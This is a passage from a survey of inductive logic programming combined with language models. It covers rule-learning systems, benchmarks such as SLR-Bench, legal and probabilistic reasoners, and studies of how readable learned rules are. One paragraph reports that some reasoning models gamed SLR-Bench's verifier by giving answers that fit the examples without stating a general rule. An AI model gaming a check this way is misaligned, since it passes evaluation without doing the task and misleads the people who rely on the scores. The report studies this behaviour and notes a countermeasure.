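The language model wrote the first rule for a straight, which defined consecutive ranks by comparing the highest and lowest cards. This rule missed the straight from ten to ace because the ace counts as 1, and Aleph added the second rule to cover it.

Yu and colleagues ran seven models five times on each kind of hand and counted a run as successful only if it produced the correct rule:

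| Setting | Success rate |
|---|---|
| Aleph alone | 0 of 9 kinds of hand |
| Model invents predicates, no checking | 58% |
| Model criticizes its own predicates | 73% |
| Prolog checks the predicates (ADVENT) | 80% |
| ADVENT without the pool | 67% |

Checking helped the weaker models most. MiMo-V2-Omni rose from 31% to 93%, while GPT-5-Codex, which started at 84%, gained little. Self-criticism was less reliable and lowered QwQ-32B's score from 62% to 49%. The pool helped with hands that combine earlier ideas, raising success on straight flushes from 63% to 94%. But it lowered success on plain flushes from 100% to 91%, a known effect of irrelevant background knowledge.

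Aleph's score of zero was due as much to its input as to its search. Aleph was given no arithmetic and no predicate for whether two cards are different, both of which a user could have supplied. When each card had a fixed position, Aleph learned six of the nine hands by itself, though it needed ten rules for the hand "one pair".

The rule for one pair also accepts three of a kind and a full house. It counted as correct because the negative examples for each hand came only from lower-ranked hands. In a knowledge base it would need an exception or a better name, such as "at least one pair".

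### Proposing the shape of a rule

Metagol is fast when it has the right metarules, but somebody has to write them. *Abductive Logical Rule Induction* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) presents ILP-CoT, in which a multimodal language model does this from a few labelled images. The model describes the images as logical facts and then proposes rules. The system keeps only the shape of each rule. For example, if the model proposes "dogs are blue", the system replaces "dogs" and "blue" with blanks, and Metagol may fill them in to get "cats are yellow". A model that misreads the images can therefore still help if its rules have the right shape.

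If Metagol finds no rule that fits, the system queries the model about each fact separately and replaces those the model no longer marks as true. If that fails too, the system has the model drop a fifth of the predicates. As a last resort, it starts again with new predicates.

Peng and colleagues tested ILP-CoT on CLEVR-Hans, a set of computer-drawn scenes in three classes. One class, for example, contains a grey sphere and a red cube. The training images also contain misleading patterns, such as large cubes that are always grey, which disappear in the test images. With Qwen-7B, a small model, the test results were:

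| Method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Qwen-7B answers directly | 51.6% |
| Same workflow, but Qwen-7B writes the final rule | 35.9% |
| ILP-CoT with Metagol | 81.9% |
| ILP-CoT with Popper in place of Metagol | 46.7% |
| NEUMANN, with vision trained on similar scenes | 97.4% |
| NEUMANN without that training | 68.2% |

ILASP, the answer set learner, did not finish within five minutes per task, while Metagol usually took less than ten seconds. The comparison favours Metagol because a proposed rule translates directly into a metarule but guides Popper and ILASP more loosely.

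Each of the 400 training puzzles in ARC-AGI-1 requires finding the hidden transformation of a coloured grid. GPT-4o solved 5.25% of them directly and 10.25% with ILP-CoT. But the same workflow without Metagol solved 9.25%, so the ILP step added only four puzzles. It added five with Gemini 2.0 Flash and one with Qwen-Max.

Metagol made a larger difference when the task included counterexamples. GPT-4o had to identify what a user's favourite images had in common. Human raters judged its rule completely correct in 38% of cases when it was given five images the user liked, but in only 14% when five disliked images were added. ILP-CoT raised this to 63% with the same ten images. Metagol rejects any rule that covers a negative example, whereas the negative images apparently only interfered with GPT-4o's reasoning.

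The method is less reliable on crowded images because the model makes more mistakes as the number of objects grows. It also relies on the model to propose the right shape, and Peng and colleagues expect this to fail for more complicated rules.

### Writing the rules directly

The simplest way to learn rules with a language model is to give it the facts and examples and ask for the rules. Gandarela, Carvalho and Freitas added a feedback loop in *Inductive Learning of Logical Theories with LLMs* (2024). The model writes a Prolog program, an interpreter runs it, and the model receives the scores and misclassified examples and tries again. The researchers varied the structure of the target program, from chains in which each predicate leads to the next, to programs with several branches, alternative rules and recursion. They also made between 10% and 30% of the data noisy by adding irrelevant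 facts or removing relevant ones.

The largest models were competitive with a leading ILP system. They struggled more with long chains of related predicates than with the overall complexity of the program. The study provides little evidence about recursion, because the researchers deleted any recursive rules from the models' programs before testing those programs.

SLR-Bench, a benchmark that Helff, Omar and colleagues (2025), in *SLR*, introduced, raises the difficulty in 20 levels. Each task describes some trains, and the model must find a rule for which ones are eastbound. On the first level there are two nearly identical trains, and a single property, such as having a long car, separates them. Later levels have more trains, a larger vocabulary and longer rules, some with arithmetic or recursion. A program generates every task from a hidden rule and tests the model's answer by running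 it. The models had one attempt at each of 1,000 tasks:

| Model | Basic | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 100% | 90% | 72% | 46% | $103 |
| o3 | 99% | 93% | 74% | 45% | $207 |
| GPT-5 mini | 99% | 82% | 41% | 20% | $12 |
| GPT-4.5 preview | 94% | 47% | 5% | 1% | $576 |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 29% | 2% | 0% | $20 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70% | 7% | 0% | 0% | $0.14 |

Models that reason at length before answering did far better than those that don't. Training Llama 3.1 8B on separate tasks from the same generator raised its scores to 54% on the easy tasks and 5% on the hard ones. The newest model in the table, GPT-5, dates from August 2025, so these scores probably understate what the models of late 2026 can do. The tasks contain no noise and need only one rule each. These conditions also favour ILP systems, but the leaderboard doesn't include any.

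### Rules in plain English

Some useful rules are hard to express with predicates, so *RLIE* (Yang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) leaves them in English. For example, one task is to predict which headlines attract more readers, and one rule learned for it is that framing something as a surprising outcome provokes curiosity.

RLIE, their system, shows a language model 20 examples and asks for five rules. The model then judges every training example by every rule, giving +1 or −1 for the two possible answers and 0 if the rule does not apply. RLIE drops rules that apply to less than a fifth of the examples. It combines the remaining judgments z₁, z₂, … by logistic regression, which gives the probability of a positive answer as

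$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(b+\beta_1 z_1+\beta_2 z_2+\cdots)}}$$

The weights β show how much each rule counts, and training pushes the weights of useless rules to zero. RLIE then prompts the model with the examples that have the largest errors to get better rules, and keeps at most ten rules. For headlines, the rule about surprise ended with a weight of 0.039, one about relatable situations with 0.005, and one about urgency with zero.

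With DeepSeek-V3.2 as the language model, Yang and colleagues compared logistic regression with putting the rules into a prompt and letting the model decide:

| Task | No rules | Rules in the prompt | Rules and weights in the prompt | Logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake reviews | 53.9% | 65.7% | 65.4% | 70.9% |
| Signs of stress in posts | 64.7% | 77.5% | 77.9% | 82.3% |
| Popular headlines | 61.2% | 66.9% | 65.2% | 67.0% |
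| Highly cited papers | 62.5% | 60.4% | 55.2% | 64.6% |
| AI-written text | 82.4% | 89.6% | 85.2% | 90.7% |
| More retweeted of two posts | 63.5% | 64.4% | 62.5% | 65.7% |

Logistic regression performed best on all six tasks. Telling the model how much weight to give each rule lowered its accuracy on five of them. So the model was better at proposing rules and applying them one by one than at weighing them against each other.

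These rules would be awkward in a knowledge base because a reasoning program cannot derive that a headline is surprising. A language model has to apply each rule to each new headline, and the results may differ between models.

### Pre-training a network to induce rules

Neural LP, ∂ILP and similar systems need retraining for every new set of predicates. *A Foundation Model for Zero-Shot Logical Rule Induction* (Phua, 2026) presents the Neural Rule Inducer, a network that trains once on random logical formulas and then produces rules for new data in a single pass.

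The network can work with unfamiliar predicates because its input leaves out their names. It describes each condition by 18 statistics, such as how often the condition holds among the positive examples and among the negative ones. These statistics are not always enough. In the lego problem, `lego_builder` and `enjoys_lego` each hold for the one positive example and for one of the three negative ones, so their rates are identical. The network therefore also uses information about which examples each condition covers, and can detect that the two conditions exclude different people.

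It has eight slots, each of which can hold one rule. For every condition j, a slot outputs a number z between 0 and 1 that says how strongly the rule includes it. If l is 1 when the condition holds for an example and 0 when it does not, the body of the rule has the value

$$C = \prod_j \bigl(1 - z_j(1-l_j)\bigr)$$

A condition with z = 0 has no effect because it contributes a factor of 1. If z is 0.95 for both lego conditions and 0 for the rest, alice gets 1, while bob and claire get 0.05. The network is trained by gradient descent, and rounding the numbers afterwards gives ordinary rules.

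Phua trained the network on formulas over 6 to 12 variables, with up to six rules of up to four conditions each. On new formulas with 12 variables, it recovered an exact equivalent in 99.5% of cases when the answer was one rule with one condition, 81.7% when it was one rule with three conditions, and 24% when it was four rules with three conditions each. Its predictions remained at least 85% accurate throughout, so a formula can predict well without being equivalent to the correct one.

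The network tolerated wrong labels well. With 30% of them flipped, its accuracy fell from 92.3% to 87.4%, while a decision tree's fell from 100% to 69.9%. On 14 real datasets, the network averaged 69.7%, compared with 82.7% for the best of eight methods that trained on each dataset separately. Twelve of these datasets had more variables than any formula the network was trained on. All the methods had a fifth of the data to learn from. The network came first on a diabetes dataset, with 68.0%, but scored 51.2% on one about cars, where the best method reached 94.2%.

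The network learns only propositional rules, which combine properties of a single case, such as having a fever and a cough. It cannot learn a rule for `grandparent`, which links two people through a third. Phua leaves relational rules to future work, so for now the method is more an alternative to decision trees than to Popper or Metagol.

### Do language models make ILP unnecessary?

The case for replacing ILP with language models begins with the labour ILP requires. A language model accepts text and images as they are, needs no mode declarations and already has a large vocabulary. Language models are also improving quickly. Scores on SLR-Bench's hard tasks rose from 0% for GPT-4o to 46% for GPT-5. A model can also run its own rules in Prolog and correct its mistakes, as in the experiments by Gandarela and colleagues.

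A learner also doesn't seem to need built-in logic. In *LLMs model how humans induce logically structured rules*, Loo, Pavlick and Feiman (2025) gave language models a psychology task in which people learn a made-up word, such as "wudsy", from labelled objects. The hidden meaning might be "blue or small, but not both". The language models matched human behaviour at least as well as the best earlier models, which start with a library of logical operations. However, the language models only had to label objects, so they could succeed without stating a rule that could be added to a knowledge base.

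Anyone can check a logical rule by running it on the examples, and ADVENT provides evidence that such checks help, since Prolog's checks raised the success rate from 58% to 80%. Defenders of ILP can cite this, but Prolog can check a rule whoever wrote it, so the result supports writing rules in logic more than finding them with ILP. The check is also incomplete, because an answer can fit the examples without stating a general rule, as `happy(alice)` does in the lego problem. In *LLMs Gaming Verifiers*, Helff, Delfosse and colleagues (2026) found that some reasoning models gave such answers on SLR-Bench. An ILP user can exclude them by keeping the names of individuals out of the language bias.

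Unlike Popper and MaxSynth, language models cannot guarantee an optimal program. The guarantee is mathematically proven, but its practical value varies. On SHOES, the rules that MaxSynth chose for their low cost were less accurate than code with no guarantee, but on Zendo they were more accurate. The guarantee also covers only programs in the space defined by the bias. If a language model writes the bias and omits the fact that pieces can touch, the best program in that space may be poor.

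GPT-5 cost about 10 cents per task on SLR-Bench, and RLIE used 12 million tokens to learn the rules for an average task, but neither study measured what an ILP system would cost on the same tasks. Ten cents is also very little compared with the cost of an expert's time, which is the main expense that language models might save. ILP has a clearer advantage once the rules exist, because applying a Prolog rule to a million cases requires no further calls to a model. The same is true of Prolog rules written by a language model, but RLIE has to call a model to apply its rules.

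Privacy is the reply with the least evidence, and none of these studies tested it directly. A hospital can run Popper on its own computers without sending records to an outside company, but it can do the same with an open-weight language model. In the SHOES and Zendo experiments, the open-weight Qwen3-32B worked about as well with MaxSynth as Claude 3.7 Sonnet did.

The last reply is that a language model may recall a rule from its training data instead of learning it from the examples, which inflates its test scores and could mislead it when the data don't follow the textbook rule. SLR-Bench avoids this by generating new tasks. Yu and colleagues avoided it by describing each poker hand as a train, with each card as a car, its suit as a shape and its rank as the size of a load. The model they questioned identified this only as a puzzle about trains. When they instead replaced the words for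 suit and rank with neutral labels such as X₁, it recognized poker at once. Removing meaningful names is therefore not enough to prevent recall, though this test did not measure how much recall would have raised the scores.

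## Putting learned rules to work in a reasoning system

A reasoning system combines learned rules with facts and rules from other sources. A learned rule must use the same predicates as the rest, it may contradict some of them, and a mistake in it can affect conclusions several inference steps later.

### Adding a rule to a knowledge base

Dovier, Dreossi and colleagues (2026), in *XAI-LAW*, describe a knowledge base of Italian criminal law. They wrote articles of the criminal code as answer set programs by hand, because those rules are fixed, and used ILASP to learn further rules from past judgments. One judgment led to this rule:

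```
damage(R,V) :- slap(R,V), agent(R), agent(V), R != V.
```

The rule means that anyone who slaps another person has done that person damage. It needed no translation because ILASP already outputs answer set programs. Other combinations are harder. A Prolog program that takes lists apart, for example, has no direct equivalent in Datalog, which lacks nested terms. Predicate names must also match. If the facts of a case used `hit` instead of `slap`, the rule would never apply, and the solver would report no error. Dovier and colleagues therefore used one predicate for each legal concept throughout the code.

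Italian courts treat earlier judgments as suggestions, so whenever a learned rule applies, the program also derives a marker, `using_judgment`. A user can then tell whether a verdict rests on the legal code alone.

Rules with many exceptions usually get a numerical score instead, and the reasoner has to interpret that score according to how it was defined. The rule that married people live in the same place had a standard confidence of 0.40 and a partial-completeness confidence of 0.67. A reasoner that treats these figures as probabilities will draw different conclusions from each. A neural rule learner's accuracy can't stand in for the scores of the rules extracted from it, because those rules may not match its predictions.

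Dovier and colleagues checked their hand-written rules against known cases, and the same test would work for learned rules. If adding the facts of a case leaves the program with no answer set, some rule is too strict and needs an exception. If the expected verdict does not follow, some rule is too weak. Conflicts between judgments are harder to settle. In 2008 Italy's highest court treated neck pain as an illness, while in 2022 a court in Bari treated it as mere pain. One legal principle favours the higher court and another favours the later ruling. The program therefore derives a fact called `contradiction` and leaves the decision to a person.

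After these checks, the solver can chain the rule with others. Leaving out the conditions that X and Y are people, three of the hand-written rules are:

```
illness(Z) :- physical_illness(Z).
cause_illness(X,Y) :- cause(X,Y,Z), illness(Z).
injuries(X,Y) :- cause_illness(X,Y), intent_to_harm(X,Y).
```

Suppose that Carlo intended to harm Beatrice and caused her a skin lesion, which the facts list as a physical illness. The solver derives that the lesion is an illness, then that Carlo caused Beatrice an illness, and finally that Carlo is guilty of causing injuries. An explanation tool prints these steps as a tree. A learned rule that neck pain is an illness would apply at the first step of the same derivation and could change the final verdict.

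### Combining rules with a network's outputs

In a neurosymbolic reasoner, some of the facts at the bottom of the chain come from a network. The simplest program in *DeepProbLog* (2018) adds two handwritten digits. Its central rule is, in essence:

```
addition(X,Y,Z) :- digit(X,A), digit(Y,B), Z is A + B.
```

X and Y are images. The network supplies the `digit` facts, with a probability for each of the ten possible readings of an image. Suppose that it gives the first image a probability of 0.7 of being a 3 and 0.3 of being a 5, and the second 0.6 of being a 5 and 0.4 of being a 3:

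| First image | Second image | Probability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.42 | 8 |
| 5 | 3 | 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12 | 8 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.7 × 0.4 = 0.28 | 6 |
| 5 | 5 | 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18 | 10 |

Two readings give 8, and they cannot both be true, so the probability that the sum is 8 is 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54. If a learned rule with probability 0.9 has this sum as its only uncertain condition, its conclusion has probability 0.9 × 0.54 ≈ 0.49.

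A standard classifier could learn to map pairs of digit images to their sums, but *Neural Probabilistic Logic Programming in DeepProbLog* (2019) points out that there is no way to give it the definition of addition. A program that contains the addition rule needs only one more rule to handle longer numbers, which multiplies by ten as it moves along a row of digits. The part that recognizes digits stays the same.

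Exact probabilities take a lot of computation when a conclusion has many derivations. *Scallop* (2023) therefore lets the user of its language, an extension of Datalog, choose among several approximations. The choice can matter a great deal when rules share a condition. The two rules about erin's happiness, for example, share one and give probabilities of 0.72 and 0.45.

| How the reasoner combines the rules | Probability that erin is happy |
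|---|---|
| Exact calculation | 0.81 |
| Add the two results, with a maximum of 1 | 1 |
| Treat the rules as independent | 0.85 |
| Minimum for "and", maximum for "or" | 0.8 |
| Keep only the most likely derivation | 0.72 |

Hillerström and Burghouts used the capped sum in Propper because it was easy to integrate. Here it turns a likely conclusion into a certain one.

### How errors accumulate

Suppose that each step of a five-step derivation is right 90% of the time and that errors are independent. All five steps are then right with probability 0.9⁵, or 59%. With ten steps the figure is 35%. To reach 90% for five steps, each step would have to be right about 98% of the time. (Wrong steps occasionally cancel out and leave a correct conclusion, which these figures ignore.)

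Errors are not independent when steps share a cause of failure. If all five steps depend on the same doubtful fact and on nothing else that could be wrong, they fail together, and the conclusion is right 90% of the time. A network that consistently swaps two symbols also makes related mistakes throughout a derivation. If the errors instead never coincide, each step fails in a different 10% of cases, and the conclusion is right only 50% of the time. If we know only that each step is 90% reliable, we can conclude only that all five are right between 50% and 90% of the time.

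A second derivation of the same conclusion can help if the two fail independently. If each is right 59% of the time, at least one will be right 83% of the time. The second derivation adds little if it starts from the same misread image as the first.

### Checking a language model's reasoning

Another way to limit accumulated errors is to check each step before taking the next. *Reason Popper-ly* does this for language models that answer questions about family relations. The questions come from CLUTRR, a benchmark of short stories in which the answer depends on a chain of 2 to 10 relations. For example, if a story mentions someone's father and the father's sister, the model must infer that the sister is that person's aunt.

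The method first builds a table of how relations combine:

1. A language model answers practice questions and writes out its reasoning, marking which steps come from the story and which it inferred.
2. A program turns each inference from two earlier steps into a triple, such as father, sister, aunt. Triples from correctly answered questions become positive examples, and the rest become negative ones. These labels are noisy, because an answer can be wrong even though most of its steps are right.
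3. Popper learns which triples belong in the table.

When the model answers a new question, a program looks up each inferred step in the table. If the table gives a different result, the program corrects the step, deletes everything after it and has the model continue from there. It repeats this until it finds no more conflicts. It leaves a step unchanged if the table doesn't include the pair of relations that the step combines.

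The researchers used 200 two-step stories to learn and validate the table, out of a sample of 3,073. They compared three arrangements: the model reasoning alone, the model extracting facts from the story while the table did all the combining, and the model reasoning with the table as a checker. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Model | 2–3 steps: alone | 2–3 steps: table combines | 2–3 steps: table checks | 8–10 steps: alone | 8–10 steps: table combines | 8–10 steps: table checks |
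|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 39 | 64 | 70 | 19 | 33 | 42 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 57 | 75 | 73 | 19 | 47 | 62 |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 66 | 78 | 78 | 14 | 42 | 63 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 87 | 89 | 90 | 57 | 67 | 71 |
| GPT-5.4 | 89 | 93 | 93 | 60 | 70 | 75 |

Checking helped every model, and it helped most on long chains. On those chains, it also worked better than using the table for all the combining, although for Claude Sonnet 4.6 the difference was smaller than the variation between test runs.

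When the table combined the facts, most remaining errors came from extracting and linking them, and these errors accumulated roughly as the formula for independent errors predicts. Assuming the chains averaged 2.5 steps in the short group and 9 in the long one, the formula predicts that accuracy in the long group would fall to 65% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and 42% for Gemma. The actual figures were 67% and 42%. GPT-5.4 did worse than predicted, at 70% instead of 77%. Qwen and Llama did better than predicted, perhaps because some of their mistakes don't depend on the length of the story.

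The checker also records the type of each error it finds. In the small models, 43% to 49% of the detected errors were wrong combinations. In GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, at least three-quarters were failures to reverse a relation. If a story describes Mildred as Gerald's daughter, for example, the chain may need the fact that Gerald is Mildred's father. Invented premises made up at most 2% of the detected errors in any model.

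These results provide little evidence about ILP itself. Popper learned individual table entries instead of general rules, and the researchers then checked the entries against a correct table and used it to fill any gaps. The experiment therefore measures the value of having a correct table, not how well Popper learned one. Kinship is also an unusually tidy subject, whereas in law or science few pairs of relations combine to give one definite result.

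### A knowledge base that keeps growing

Adding each new rule to the background knowledge helps a learner only if it reuses the rule often enough. For a learner such as Metagol, the number of programs with n rules is at most

$$(m\,p^{\,j+1})^n$$

where p is the number of predicates and m is the number of metarules, each with at most j conditions. With 10 predicates, four metarules and two conditions, there are up to 64 billion programs of three rules. If an additional predicate makes a two-rule solution possible, the learner has to search only about 28 million programs. If the predicate is useless, the three-rule space becomes 2.4 times as large. A thousand useless predicates would make it about 10¹⁸ times as large.

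Cropper (2019), in *Forgetting to Learn Logic Programs*, tested a remedy called Forgetgol, a version of Metagol that can stop using some of what it has learned. It keeps the definitions of forgotten predicates so that existing programs still run, but doesn't use those predicates in new programs. Its more successful method replaces invented predicates with their definitions, then forgets one of any two predicates that turn out to have the same rule.

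In one experiment, the tasks were to build lego structures on a row of six positions. A learner that remembered everything got worse after 12,000 tasks, and with 20,000 it solved only about 80% of them. Forgetgol solved all of them and was three times as fast. In the other experiment, a robot had to move itself and a ball around a grid. Here, remembering everything lowered the success rate by less than 1%, but Forgetgol was still twice as fast with 20,000 tasks. The learner could almost always reuse an earlier program, so it rarely had to find one with more than two rules.

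Removing duplicates does not help if every stored program is different. Cropper also tried estimating whether each predicate was worth keeping, but this method rarely removed any and did no better than keeping them all.

Neural learners have the opposite problem, because training on a new task can overwrite what they learned before. *Neuro-Logic Lifelong Learning* presents a network with shared layers, which store rules for use across tasks, and a separate layer for each task. The researchers trained it on sequences of four related tasks. In one sequence, it first had to learn which points in a graph are next to a red point, and later which have several red points exactly two links away.

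On graphs and trees, the network learned the later tasks clearly faster than networks trained on each task separately, but on arithmetic the difference was small. In a planning problem with six blocks, the shared layers helped only on the two hardest of five tasks. Errors on earlier tasks rose as training went on, but mixing in old examples prevented this. In the tree sequence, learning the second task eliminated the remaining error on the first. But the learned rules are spread across the network's weights, so nobody can read or edit them directly.

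Neither approach prevents a learner from building on its own mistakes. In the experiments, Cropper counted a task as solved once the learner found a program that fitted its single example, and did not measure accuracy on new cases. A program that fits by coincidence can therefore become part of many later ones. Once someone notices a mistake, explicit rules make it easier to repair, because correcting one definition corrects every program that uses it.

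### Can people read the rules?

In 1988 Donald Michie proposed testing whether a machine learning program can teach people what it has learned, so that they do better than they would by studying the data themselves. *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues, 2018) reports the first demonstration of a system that passed this test.

In one experiment, researchers disguised the `grandparent` relation as a chemistry problem with made-up substances and gave it to 43 students who knew some Prolog. About half first studied the examples and tried to work out the rule, but only one succeeded. The others in this group averaged 1.76 out of 7 on questions about new cases, and 5.24 after they saw the rules that Metagol had learned. Students who had seen only the rules averaged 4.33, which was not significantly different from 5.24, so practice alone does not explain the improvement.

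A separate experiment with 78 students tested what makes a program readable and found that meaningful names helped. Students who could tell what a program defined also answered more questions about it correctly. Only 32 students correctly named the recursive program `ancestor`. They averaged 5.75 out of 7, while those who named it wrongly averaged 3.08. An invented predicate meaning "parent" made little difference overall. It reduced `greatgrandparent` from eight rules to three, but there was only weak evidence that this helped, and only under the hardest conditions.

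Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, found that learned rules can also do harm. They used a disguised version of noughts and crosses. An ILP system had learned how to win in one, two or three moves, and the researchers turned its rules into text and pictures. The rule for winning in two moves is:

```
win_2(A,B) :- move(A,B), win_2_1(B).
win_2_1(B) :- number_of_pairs(B,x,2), number_of_pairs(B,o,0).
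```

A pair is a line with two of a player's marks and an empty third square. The rule therefore recommends a move that creates two threats and leaves the opponent with none.

The main comparison involved 58 people recruited online, half of whom saw explanations during training. The explanations improved performance on positions that could be won in two moves. They had no significant effect on wins in one move, where the rule only describes what a player would check anyway. On wins in three moves, people did worse after seeing the explanations. The full strategy for these wins takes seven rules, and participants could rarely describe more than a small part of it. Ai and colleagues suggest that people learned fragments of the strategy and then misapplied them.

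The samples were small, and the researchers left out people whose initial scores were unusually high or low. Three earlier trials with ordinary noughts and crosses had found no consistent effect. Still, the two studies suggest that a learned rule helps when it is short and saves the reader some work. Neither study gave people a faulty rule to find and correct, so they are better evidence that people can use learned rules than that people can repair them.

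### What applications have measured

Even a rule that is easy to read can be unreliable. In *Explaining Weather Bulletins via ILP*, Santi, Dal Palù and colleagues (2026) used FastLAS to explain why forecasters in north-eastern Italy chose particular weather symbols for nine places on a map. One learned rule gives Trieste the "mostly clear" symbol in summer if it has less than three hours of cloud, the humidity falls in the afternoon and an east wind blows in the morning.

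The rules that FastLAS learned were about 84% accurate on the training data but only 57% accurate on days outside that data. On those days, recall, the share of actual cases that the rules identified, was between 28% and 34%.

The settings may explain much of this gap. The data covered only 70 days, and each rule applied to one place in one season, which left an average of 14 training examples for each combination. The penalty for leaving an example uncovered was 1,000, while the penalty for adding a condition could be as low as 1 or 2, which strongly favored fitting rules to accidents in the data. Some versions of the task also needed more than 128 GB of memory, which forced Santi and colleagues to combine measurements from different heights. They emphasize that they wanted explanations more than predictions, but a rule that fails on new days is also doubtful as an account of how forecasters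 think.

Dovier and colleagues measured the legal system's speed, but not how often its learned rules would decide a new case correctly. Most of the learning tasks used about 22 past judgments. ILASP took 0.2 seconds to choose from 11 candidate rules that the researchers had written, and about nine minutes when it generated 93,996 candidates for the articles on beating and personal injury. For some other parts of the legal code, generating the candidates automatically would have needed too much memory. The text explanations took less than a tenth of a second on average.

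GenEth used ILP to learn ethical principles from cases that people had judged. Such principles are hard to test, because the only available standard is more human judgment. If the judges all overlook the same consideration, the learned principle will probably omit it too.

Cropper and Dumančić describe the Robot Scientist, a system that used ILP to propose hypotheses about yeast genes, designed experiments to test them, ran them with laboratory equipment and revised its hypotheses based on the results. They credit it as the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge independently. The experiments could expose a wrong hypothesis before the system built on it, a check unavailable to a learner with only a fixed set of past cases.
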